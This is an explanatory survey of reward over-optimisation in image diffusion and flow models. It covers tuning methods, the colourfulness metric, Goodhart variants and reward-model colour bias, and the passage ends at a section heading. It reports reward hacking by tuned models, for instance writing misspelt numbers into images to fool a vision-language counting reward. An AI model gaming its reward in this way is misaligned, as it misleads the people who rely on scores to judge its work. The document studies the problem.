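# Reward over-optimisation in image diffusion models: oversaturated colours and lost realism

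## Image diffusion models, reward tuning and proxy rewards

An image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, usually guided by a written prompt. It learns from a large collection of captioned images, and its output resembles that collection, including its dull pictures. Developers usually want something narrower, such as attractive pictures or pictures that closely match their prompts. Many therefore take this base model and train it again to raise a score that a computer can give each picture, a process called reward tuning. If the tuning goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse. Colours become oversaturated, meaning more intense than in comparable photographs or than the prompt calls for. One style also takes over, and surfaces stop looking real. This failure is called reward over-optimisation.

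### Denoising

Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling images. Take a clean image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ between 0 and $T$, and mix in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}$$

The noise level $\sigma_t$ grows with the step number $t$, until almost nothing of the image remains at $t=T$. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy image $x_t$, the step number and the prompt $c$. In the notation of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), training minimises the average squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$.

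Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the procedure that makes the picture, draws pure noise $x_T$ and then repeats two operations. It removes the predicted noise to get a guess at the finished picture,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

and then puts most of that noise back, at the slightly lower level of the next step: $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. The first guesses are blurry. Early steps settle the layout of the picture and late steps its fine detail. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that does all this on a compressed version of the image and leaves a decoder to produce the pixels.

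This sampler is deterministic after the initial draw of noise. Other samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, so each step is a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network sets and whose variance is fixed in advance. One reward-tuning method depends on this added randomness.

Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image and $x_1$ is the noise. The network predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which the sampler follows backwards from noise to image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives both kinds of model from a learned velocity field that carries noise to data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, call flow matching the dominant choice for recent image and video generators, so most current work on reward tuning concerns it.

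### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image models lean heavily on one further device. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), trained a single network both with its condition and with a blank in place of it, which lets the same network predict the noise either way. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions. In the form that *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives,

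$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank prompt and $s$ the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. Clark and colleagues write the same thing as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$, where no guidance means $w=0$, so a reader comparing scales across papers has to check which convention is in force. High scales also saturate colours with no reward anywhere in sight, which complicates any attempt to blame the reward for a garish picture.

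### What reward tuning maximises

The usual objective is short. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big]$$

That is the average reward $r$ of the final picture $x_0$, taken over prompts $c$ and the pictures the model generates for them. The reward can be any function that returns a number, such as compressed file size, a measure of colourfulness or a prediction of how much people will like the picture. The formula has no term for the base model, real photographs or variety, so a model that always gave the same top-scoring picture for a given prompt would maximise it.

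Researchers pursue this objective in three main ways.

#### Policy gradients

Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats generation as a chain of decisions. At each step the situation consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives only at the end. With a sampler that adds noise at every step, each decision is a draw from a known Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute exactly. That makes the following estimate of the gradient possible:

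$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

The method generates pictures, scores them, and changes the weights so that the denoising steps behind high-scoring pictures become more probable. Black and colleagues first subtracted the average reward for each prompt and divided by the standard deviation, which makes the steps behind below-average pictures less probable. The method uses only the score, however it is computed, so they could tune Stable Diffusion towards small JPEG files and, in a separate run, towards large ones.

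The same idea now dominates in another form. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came from language models, and Liu and colleagues carried it over to flow matching. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ pictures, and each picture's advantage is its standing within the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Pictures with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so, while a clipping rule limits the gain from a large change in any one update. As a side effect of dividing by the spread, a group whose scores differ only in the second decimal place affects the weights as much as a group whose scores differ widely.

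Ordinary flow sampling is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn, so it gives the method no decisions to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote the sampler to add noise at each step while keeping the same distribution of images at every noise level. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%.

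Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. Some of the newer methods drop the step-by-step probabilities. DiffusionNFT, for example, sorts finished pictures into high and low scorers, adds noise to them again as in ordinary training, and teaches the model to favour the high scorers over the low ones. Liu, He and Li describe it as 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

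#### Backpropagation through the sampler

When the reward is a differentiable function of the image, its gradient can be used to update the diffusion model's weights directly. Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), by Clark and colleagues (2023), generates an image, scores it, and backpropagates the reward gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps into the weights. Backpropagating through all 50 steps uses a lot of memory, and the gradients can explode. Backpropagating through only the last few steps worked better, and using the last step alone was the most compute-efficient. ReFL (2023) stops denoising at a random late step and scores the one-step prediction $\hat{x}_0$ instead of the finished image. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), also backpropagates the reward gradient into the model.

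With reward backpropagation, Clark and colleagues raised the score of a widely used aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. But these early methods train only the late steps, when the layout is already fixed. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) tries to fix this by using the known noise to reconstruct the clean image in one calculation from any noisy stage, so that the early steps also receive a signal. Another limit is that many recent rewards run through language models and have no usable derivative. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a differentiable imitation of the reward. Work on reward backpropagation continues for flow models, as in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation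 for Flow Matching* (2026).

#### Reward guidance

The third way keeps the model's weights fixed. During generation, the sampler shifts the picture in the direction that raises the reward, much as classifier-free guidance shifts it towards the prompt. A reward model trained on clean pictures is unreliable on noisy ones, so a common remedy is to score the current estimate of the clean picture, $\hat{x}_0$, at each step. Other methods search for a better starting noise or a better encoding of the prompt. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) groups these methods together because they all use a differentiable reward model to optimise part of the input during generation.

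Black and colleagues compared one guidance method with DDPO on the single prompt "wolf", with 50 samples each. The base model had an aesthetic score of 5.95, guidance reached 6.14, and DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 reward queries. Guidance took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for DDPO. One prompt and one 2023 method are not enough to settle which approach is stronger, but in general tuning needs extra compute only during training, while guidance needs it for every picture.

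A neighbouring family, which includes Diffusion-DPO, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures and never computes a separate score.

### Where the reward comes from

Some rewards are plain calculations. Most of the ones that matter commercially are reward models, networks that learn to predict human ratings or choices. In the standard recipe people look at two pictures for the same prompt and pick one, and the network learns to give the winner $x^w$ a higher score than the loser $x^l$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a probability:

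$$P(x^w \text{ beats } x^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(x^w, c)}}{e^{r(x^w, c)} + e^{r(x^l, c)}}$$

The reward model is trained to make the choices people made between images as probable as possible. The predicted probability that people prefer one image to another depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. An image that scores 1 point higher is predicted to win about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher about 88%. Training does not determine the right score for kinds of images that no rater saw.

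PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward date from 2023 and remain in wide use. The LAION aesthetic predictor, from 2022, is simpler. It is a linear function of image features from CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, and was fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. According to Black and colleagues, the highest-rated images in that set are mostly artwork. Newer reward models, such as UnifiedReward and RewardDance, are built on large multimodal language models. RewardDance has up to 26 billion parameters and generates a written assessment before its score. One disputed point about the cause of oversaturation is whether such models favour vivid colour and pass that bias on to the images.

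### Measuring the distance travelled

Fidelity means how closely generated images resemble a reference in detail and colour. The reference can be either real images or the base model's output, and the choice matters because the base model may not be photorealistic. Fidelity is usually measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between two sets of images in a network's feature space. A lower FID means the sets are closer. Because FID compares sets, it cannot be used to score a single image.

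The other common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the models themselves. For a tuned model $p$ and its base $q$, it is the average of $\log\,(p(x)/q(x))$ over pictures $x$ from the tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it measures how far the model has moved, whether or not the move was an improvement. For samplers that add noise, the divergence at each step is the squared distance between the centres of the two models' Gaussians, divided by twice their common variance. A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a coefficient $\beta$, which the developer chooses, and subtracts the result from the reward.

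### When the score and the pictures part company

Every reward that a computer can calculate is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true objective, also called the gold reward, which might be a careful human judgement of the picture. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that a higher proxy reward tends to go with real improvement early in training. Continued optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. In a typical run, the proxy reward therefore rises throughout, while the true objective rises at first, peaks and then falls.

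Over-optimisation means tuning past that peak. Many papers call it reward hacking, though some use the term more loosely to cover any loss of variety as well as a loss of quality.

Experiments in 2023 already showed clear over-optimisation. When Black and colleagues rewarded large file sizes, the pictures became high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. When they used a vision-language model to reward pictures of a given number of animals, the tuned model began writing the number into the image. One sample had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Clark and colleagues' pictures improved at first, then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring image. Liu, He and Li describe the current form of the problem in diffusion and flow models, where the reward keeps rising late in training while artefacts appear, colours oversaturate and the style grows monotonous.

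A decline in true quality is harder to measure than a rise in the proxy reward, because the true objective rarely has a numerical score. Researchers mostly substitute a second automatic score. Black and colleagues tuned on ImageReward and tracked the LAION predictor, which began to drop within 25,000 reward queries for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park". Liu and colleagues, with the KL penalty switched off, raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% while the score from a separate quality-rating network fell from 4.07 to 2.77. When they tuned on PickScore instead, again without the penalty, the quality scores did not fall, even though different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. They attribute this to overlap between PickScore and the scores they used as a check. A second network trained on similar human preferences can miss the same faults as the first.

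## What happens when the reward is a colour score

Over-optimisation is easiest to see with a hand-written reward, because the formula is short enough for a reader to spot what it leaves out. The usual formula for colour comes from Hasler and Süsstrunk's *Measuring Colourfulness in Natural Images* (2003), which was part of an effort to judge how compression and unreliable transmission affect the look of a picture. They asked people to rate images in seven categories of colourfulness, fitted a formula to the ratings and reported a correlation of over 90%.

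### The colourfulness formula

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, $R$, $G$ and $B$, between 0 and 255. The formula combines them into two differences:

$$rg = R - G, \qquad yb = \tfrac{1}{2}(R+G) - B$$

The value $rg$ is positive for reddish pixels and negative for greenish ones, while $yb$ is positive for yellowish pixels and negative for bluish ones. A grey pixel has zero for both. The next step is to take the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each difference over the whole picture. The score, as *ColorNet* (2019) gives it, is

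$$C = \sqrt{\sigma_{rg}^2 + \sigma_{yb}^2} + 0.3\sqrt{\mu_{rg}^2 + \mu_{yb}^2}$$

The standard deviation term measures how widely the picture's colours spread, and the mean term measures how far its average colour lies from grey.

On ordinary pictures, the Hasler–Süsstrunk score agrees well with human judgements of colourfulness. For *A Study of Image Colourfulness*, 516 people compared pairs drawn from 100 images, and the score matched their answers better than the study's own metric or another from the literature. *ColorNet*, which proposes a neural network for the same task, reports a correlation of 0.84 between the Hasler–Süsstrunk score and human ratings. But people in these studies judged how colourful a picture was, not whether it was good, so a high correlation is no evidence that a higher score makes a better picture.

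### Turning up the colour

Suppose a pixel has grey value $L$, which can be the average of its three channels or any other measure of its lightness. Now move every channel away from $L$ by a factor $k$:

$$R' = L + k(R-L), \quad G' = L + k(G-L), \quad B' = L + k(B-L)$$

With $k=0$ the picture turns grey, with $k=1$ nothing changes, and above 1 the picture becomes more saturated, much as it does under the saturation slider in photo software. Putting the new values into the two differences gives

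$$R'-G' = k(R-G), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(R'+G') - B' = k\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(R+G) - B\right]$$

The grey value cancels, so every $rg$ and $yb$ in the picture is multiplied by $k$. Their means and standard deviations scale by the same factor, which gives $C' = kC$ exactly. Doubling the saturation therefore doubles the score for any picture.

This holds until some channel hits 0 or 255 and has to stop there. Take a picture with only two pixels, a muted brick colour and a muted blue, each with an average channel value of 120:

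| $k$ | Brick pixel (R, G, B) | Blue pixel (R, G, B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, 110, 100 | 100, 120, 140 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 180, 100, 80 | 80, 120, 160 | 90.9 |
| 4 | 240, 80, 40 | 40, 120, 200 | 181.7 |
| 6 | 255, 60, 0 | 0, 120, 240 | 242.6 |
| 10 | 255, 20, 0 | 0, 120, 255 | 262.5 |

At $k=1$ the $rg$ values are 40 and −20 and the $yb$ values are 30 and −30. Both standard deviations are therefore 30, the means are 10 and 0, and the score is $\sqrt{1800} + 0.3 \times 10 = 45.4$. Clipping starts at $k=4.5$, when the brick pixel's red channel reaches 255 and its colour is close to pure red. After that the score keeps growing, but more slowly.

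So the formula has no penalty for too much colour. A 10% boost adds 9 points to an already vivid picture at $k=2$, compared with 4.5 at $k=1$. A method that follows the gradient of the score is led to nearly the same stretch as the slider produces, because the gradient of the spread term pushes each pixel away from the picture's average colour, and pushes harder the further away the pixel already is.

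The formula also uses only averages over pixels, so shuffling the pixels leaves the score unchanged. The highest possible score, about 298, goes to pictures made only of pure red, green, cyan and magenta pixels, in the right proportions and in any arrangement.

### A colourisation model tuned for colour

In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google (2023) used a colour reward of their own design to tune a colourisation model, which adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The model predicts 256 codes one after another, and a second network turns them into a picture, so it is not a diffusion model.

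Colourisation models tend to produce faded colours. A grey value is compatible with many colours, and as Li, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Language-based Image Colorization*, explain, models tend to average the possibilities, which comes out greyish. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that a user may prefer something vivid. They converted each picture to the Lab colour space, which separates lightness from two colour coordinates $a$ and $b$, and multiplied two quantities:

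$$r = \big(\text{share of pixels with } a^2+b^2 > 10\big) \times \Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The vividness term is the share of pixels past the threshold. The sum is the entropy of hue, where $p_i$ is the proportion of the picture in the $i$-th of seven hue ranges. It is zero when the whole picture falls in one range and largest when all seven are equally common. For tuning, the team used a simple form of policy gradient. They generated two colourings of each photograph and made the first more probable if its reward was higher than the second's and less probable if it was lower, in proportion to the difference.

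After 1,000 steps, the vividness term had risen from 0.46 to 0.97, the hue entropy from 1.03 to 1.84, and the combined reward from 0.41 to 1.79. Pinto and colleagues counted this as a success, which it was by their stated aim of vivid and colourful pictures. They also describe such pictures as more visually appealing, and offer a set of randomly chosen examples as evidence.

The vividness term requires only a faint tint, while the hue term rewards a wide range of hues. On the usual Lab scale, a pixel passes the vividness test at about 3.2 units from grey, and any further saturation adds nothing to the term. A pure red is more than 100 units from grey. If the hue entropy uses natural logarithms, its maximum with seven ranges is 1.95. The tuned model reached 1.84, or 95% of that, which is equivalent to a little over six equally common hues, up from fewer than three before tuning. (With base-2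 logarithms, the figures are about three and a half hues, up from two.) Many real scenes have only one or two hues. A correctly coloured lawn under a white sky would have almost no hue entropy, and because the reward is a product, its score would be close to zero.

Pinto and colleagues did not measure whether the colours were right, although their base model learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, so original colours were available for comparison. They also did not compute FID, collect human ratings or continue tuning beyond 1,000 steps. For object detection and image segmentation, the same paper plots the reward against the standard accuracy metric during tuning and finds that the two rise together, but it had no second metric to plot for colourisation. They warn that a model "may instead exploit weaknesses in the reward definition", but they used no penalty for moving away from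 the base model because they saw no need for one. The experiment is good evidence that a colour score is easy to raise, but it does not show whether image quality had already peaked by step 1,000.

### Pictures that fool the metric

Li and colleagues compared about twenty colourisation methods and used colourfulness as one of the standard scores. They show pictures in which a red sky, blue ghosting around objects or oversaturation raised the score significantly. This is to be expected, because the score rises with the spread of colours, which is wide when a red sky sits beside green trees, and *Measuring Colourfulness in Natural Images* set aside all questions of hue.

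They also asked 31 volunteers to choose up to five colourings of each of 40 photographs, based on realism and freedom from colour errors. The table shows each method's share of the votes and its average colourfulness. The real photographs had an average colourfulness of 43.5.

| Method | Colourfulness | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| HistoryNet | 18.0 | 0.7% |
| DeOldify | 24.5 | 1.0% |
| Color-Turbo | 33.9 | 14.9% |
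| L-CAD | 38.6 | 11.9% |
| DDColor | 40.9 | 8.6% |
| ColorFormer | 41.5 | 3.0% |
| BigColor | 48.3 | 6.3% |
| DISCO | 51.7 | 3.6% |
| COCO-LC | 59.0 | 9.2% |

Very faded methods did badly, and the most colourful method lost to two that were duller than the photographs. This suggests that people prefer moderate colourfulness, but the evidence is thin. The methods differ in much besides saturation, and ColorFormer won few votes even though it came closest to the real photographs in colourfulness. Color-Turbo, the winner, is Li and colleagues' own method. When they gave the models written colour instructions, the gap between COCO-LC and Color-Turbo shrank to 15% against 17.8%. Color-Turbo's colourfulness can be adjusted, and raising it to 40.9 cut the method's share of the votes from 14.9% to 10.2%. This is the closest to a controlled comparison here, though the same adjustment also makes the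 model follow the outlines of objects less closely, so colour bleeds.

In the same benchmark, Li and colleagues worried that FID was unfairly high for methods that produce vivid colours. They rescaled the saturation of each generated picture until its colourfulness was as close as possible to that of the original, then computed FID again. This reverses the operation in the derivation above, and if nothing clips, the right factor is the ratio of the two colourfulness scores. COCO-LC's FID fell from 16.8 to 11.5, while Color-Turbo's hardly moved. Rescaling saturation therefore removed nearly a third of COCO-LC's distance from real photographs, but it cannot correct other faults, such as a red sky or detail lost to clipping.

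### Brightness rewards on a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model has more freedom than a colourisation model, which starts from a photograph that fixes most of the picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) rewarded a text-to-image model for the average value of all the pixels, about the simplest reward possible, in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. More recently, researchers have rewarded blueness on the flow-matching model FLUX.1, an experiment mostly relevant to the choice of algorithm.

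Direct noise optimisation is a form of reward guidance that generates a picture, scores it, backpropagates the score to adjust the noise, and generates again. Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a sampler that adds noise at each of its 50 steps. They adjusted all of that noise as well as the starting noise, because adjusting more numbers made the reward climb faster.

With the prompt "black duck" and a reward for brightness, the duck turned white after 50 adjustments. A bright duck and a bright background raise the reward equally, and the reward does not depend on the prompt. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 random seeds, rewarding brightness for prompts of the form "black" plus an animal and darkness for "white" plus an animal. They chose these contradictions because they make the failure easy to trigger and easy to check by eye. They tracked the failure with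 CLIP and a second image–text matching model.

Their explanation is that the network was trained only on typical Gaussian noise, and optimisation moves the noise towards values that a Gaussian draw would almost never produce. The network makes large errors on these values, so the picture drifts away from what the base model would normally generate. Tang and colleagues show this drift more clearly with a small diffusion model trained to generate points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2. They rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring, and after 1,000 adjustments every generated point had left the ring.

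Subtracting reward when the noise became improbable slowed optimisation a little and kept the pictures much closer to their prompts. For the prompt "black rabbit", the run with this penalty was more likely to keep the animal black and brighten the background instead, at about the same brightness as a picture made without the penalty. This is useful because base models struggle to produce pure white or pure black backgrounds from a prompt alone. Extreme brightness can therefore be what a user wants, and the problem was that the optimiser tended to apply it to the rabbit when there was no penalty.

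The same method strayed more slowly when the reward was a learned human-preference score. However, *MIRA* (2025) shows it reaching a high aesthetic score for "an image of a fly" with a picture that no longer follows the prompt.

### File sizes and animal counts

Black and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for file size and for the right number of animals, are the best-known early cases, and they help show how a model satisfies a simple score. Rewarding small JPEG files made the tuned model drop the background and smooth over the rest. Rewarding large files favoured noise and sharp edges because JPEG compresses both badly.

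The counting reward measured how similar the prompt was to a description of the picture written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA's descriptions tend to follow any text in a picture, a known weakness to what researchers call typographic attacks, so the misspelt number above the turtles could earn the reward. With the same kind of reward and prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like during tuning, although style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that the training images of animals doing human things are mostly cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily, but they did not test either idea.

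For each method, Black and colleagues looked for the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) before the pictures began to deteriorate and took their sample pictures from it, so the samples don't show what happens with further training. They disclose this and call over-optimisation an important area for future work. They had to choose the stopping point by eye, since the reward was still rising.

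### Which kind of Goodhart failure is this?

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about a rising colour score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four: regressional, causal, adversarial and extremal. Garrabrant had proposed the scheme in an earlier post, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2018).

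#### Regressional

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works with the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ an error. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed, and both are counted from their averages, then the expected goal at a given measure $m$ is

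$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}$$

The fraction is positive, so pushing the measure up still improves the goal on average, but by less than the measure increases. This does not explain why a picture would get worse as its score rises. The same paper shows that a heavy-tailed error, in which enormous values are not so rare, can make the correlation negative among the top scorers. That would produce a decline, but I don't think it fits colour well, because the error there is hardly random. Turning the slider raises the score of any picture by a known amount.

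#### Causal

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in language models. Informative answers may be both long and good, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it better. Similarly, good light and a lively subject make a photograph both colourful and attractive, but boosting the saturation improves neither the light nor the subject. This probably describes the hue reward in the colourisation experiment quite well, since spreading seven hues over a lawn does not make it a flower bed. It can only partly explain what happens with saturation, because on a purely causal account extra colour would never help, even in a faded picture. The faded colourings in Li and colleagues' vote did very badly, which suggests that some extra colour does help,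 although those methods had other weaknesses.

#### Adversarial

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial case as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for a model that actively manipulates its reward, which its own models were too weak to do. The turtles resemble this case, but ordinary trial and error is enough to explain them. The image model received only a number from LLaVA. Some samples happened to contain letters, those samples scored well, and tuning made letters more common. One can still call that adversarial if the optimiser counts as the adversary, but the term isn't needed to explain a saturated sunset.

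#### Extremal

That leaves extremal Goodhart, which fits oversaturation best. In this form, optimisation pushes past the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary pictures, more colour often means a better picture, or at least a less faded one. Past some point, more colour makes the picture worse, but the score keeps rising linearly. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) includes pictures with low aesthetic ratings whose range of colours is very large or very small because informed observers deliberately saturated or desaturated them. The observers were trying to make the pictures ugly, so these examples show that both extremes can be bad but give little evidence of where more colour starts to make a picture worse.

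The large JPEG files are a more extreme example, since they are pure noise, which is far from anything the base model produces. The white duck is a less obvious example, because white ducks are common in photographs and the picture is an outlier only for the prompt "black duck".

*Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. With colourfulness, though, the change is gradual, and the risky range of scores can be identified beforehand. Li and colleagues' photographs averaged 43.5 on a scale that runs to about 298, so most of the scale lies far above a typical photograph, and a model can raise its score simply by turning up the colour.

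## The view that the reward model is at fault

Many researchers think reward models such as HPS and PickScore capture only part of what people want from a picture, even though they learn from human choices and might be expected to penalise lurid images. The colourfulness formula has the same gap, but the gap is harder to see in a reward model because it is spread over millions of weights that nobody can interpret by reading them. On this view, optimisation exposes the gap by producing pictures that score well but look bad, and the solution is to fix the reward.

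Clark and colleagues drew this lesson in 2023, after their tuned models collapsed. Hong, Kao and colleagues argue at more length in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that current rewards contain nothing to stop a model from gaining points with garish or distorted pictures. They argue that an extra reward aimed at those faults can act as a safeguard.

The view is partly true by definition, because tuning can raise a proxy reward while lowering the true objective only if the two differ. The claim that needs testing is that researchers can find and correct the difference, then keep tuning safely. Others hold that even with a sound reward, tuning ends in collapse if nothing restrains the model.

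### Recoloured photographs

A reward model's response to colour can be tested most directly on real photographs, without an image generator. In *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) scaled the saturation of real photographs and compared each new score with the score of the unaltered picture. They tested PickScore, ImageReward, MPS (another model trained on human preferences) and HPSv3, a 2025 successor to the original HPS. These models consistently gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions. Scaling the saturation leaves content and layout unchanged, so only colour can account for the difference.

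Fang and colleagues also gave the same prompts for realistic pictures to a range of generators, and most produced images with higher saturation and contrast than real photographs. They attribute this to developers optimising for scores that favour vivid colour. That is plausible, but they did not tune a generator to check it, and classifier-free guidance also increases saturation.

Proponents of this view also trace the bias to the human raters, who often choose the more vivid picture even when the prompt asks for realism. If that is right, the reward models have learned the raters' preferences accurately, and fitting the same choices more closely would not help. The raters would need a different question, such as which picture looks more like a photograph.

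The bias can even outweigh an explicit instruction. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026) shows two pictures for a prompt that asks for a White House hallway in the style of a 1960s black-and-white film. HPSv3 gives the black-and-white picture 9.276 and the colour picture 10.953. This is one pair, chosen to illustrate the problem, and the pictures may differ in other ways. But Lim and Gandelsman also used HPSv3 as a training reward, and the results of that experiment are stronger evidence.

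### Training on HPSv3 with a frozen generator

Lim and Gandelsman trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose the settings for each picture, and left the image model's weights unchanged. The language model set the prompt text, the negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), the guidance scale and the noise schedule, and could vary them between parts of the denoising process. They trained the language model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using two flow-matching image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

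The table shows how often the resulting pictures beat pictures made with the default settings after training on HPSv3. The second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is a vision-language model that compared the pictures on looks and faithfulness to the prompt. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Image model | Setting the language model controlled | Wins under HPSv3 | Wins under Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prompt | 65.4% | 37.7% |
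| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Negative prompt | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Guidance scale | 63.3% | 42.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Noise schedule | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Prompt | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Negative prompt | 42.5% | 65.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Guidance scale | 65.0% | 47.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Noise schedule | 65.8% | 57.9% |

The HPSv3 score improved in six of the eight cases, but in four of those six the Gemini judge preferred the default pictures. The worst result came from rewriting prompts for FLUX.1-dev. Lim and Gandelsman report that the pictures were often attractive on their own but missed small, important details of the request. Rewriting the prompt gives the language model far more freedom than adjusting a noise schedule, so it makes sense that it did the most damage.

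Lim and Gandelsman expected a frozen image model to limit reward hacking, because its distribution of pictures stays intact. The result suggests that a biased reward does not need access to the image model's weights. A lack of restraint could still be part of the explanation, since the penalty on the language model's drift was almost zero after step 150. But when they trained the language model to maximise Gemini's preferences, the outcome was very different. For FLUX.1-dev prompts, the pictures won 60.3% of comparisons under Gemini and 57.5% under HPSv3, which was not used in that training. In a separate study of Stable Diffusion 3.5, people also preferred the Gemini-trained pictures to the default ones, though only by 55.8% to 44.2% on ordinary requests. The difference between the two training runs is good evidence for the faulty-reward view, because the reward was the main thing that changed.

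### Janus-Pro tuned on HPS and an object detector

Hong and colleagues studied the more usual case, in which training changes the image generator itself. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is an autoregressive model, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, rather than a diffusion model. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using either one reward or two together, and tracked eight scores during training.

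Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt. The pictures had vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and many became oversaturated and unrealistic. Training on Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check whether the requested objects are present, raised the detector's score but lowered the HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores. The pictures became simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Training on both rewards gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked saturated. PickScore and two other scores not used in training did not rise consistently under any reward.

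Every version also produced structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of these rewards reliably detects such faults.

The paper plots only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metric values began to collapse shortly afterwards, and it does not explain the collapse. If the HPS score fell too, this was a breakdown of training rather than over-optimisation.

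### Can reward models see artefacts?

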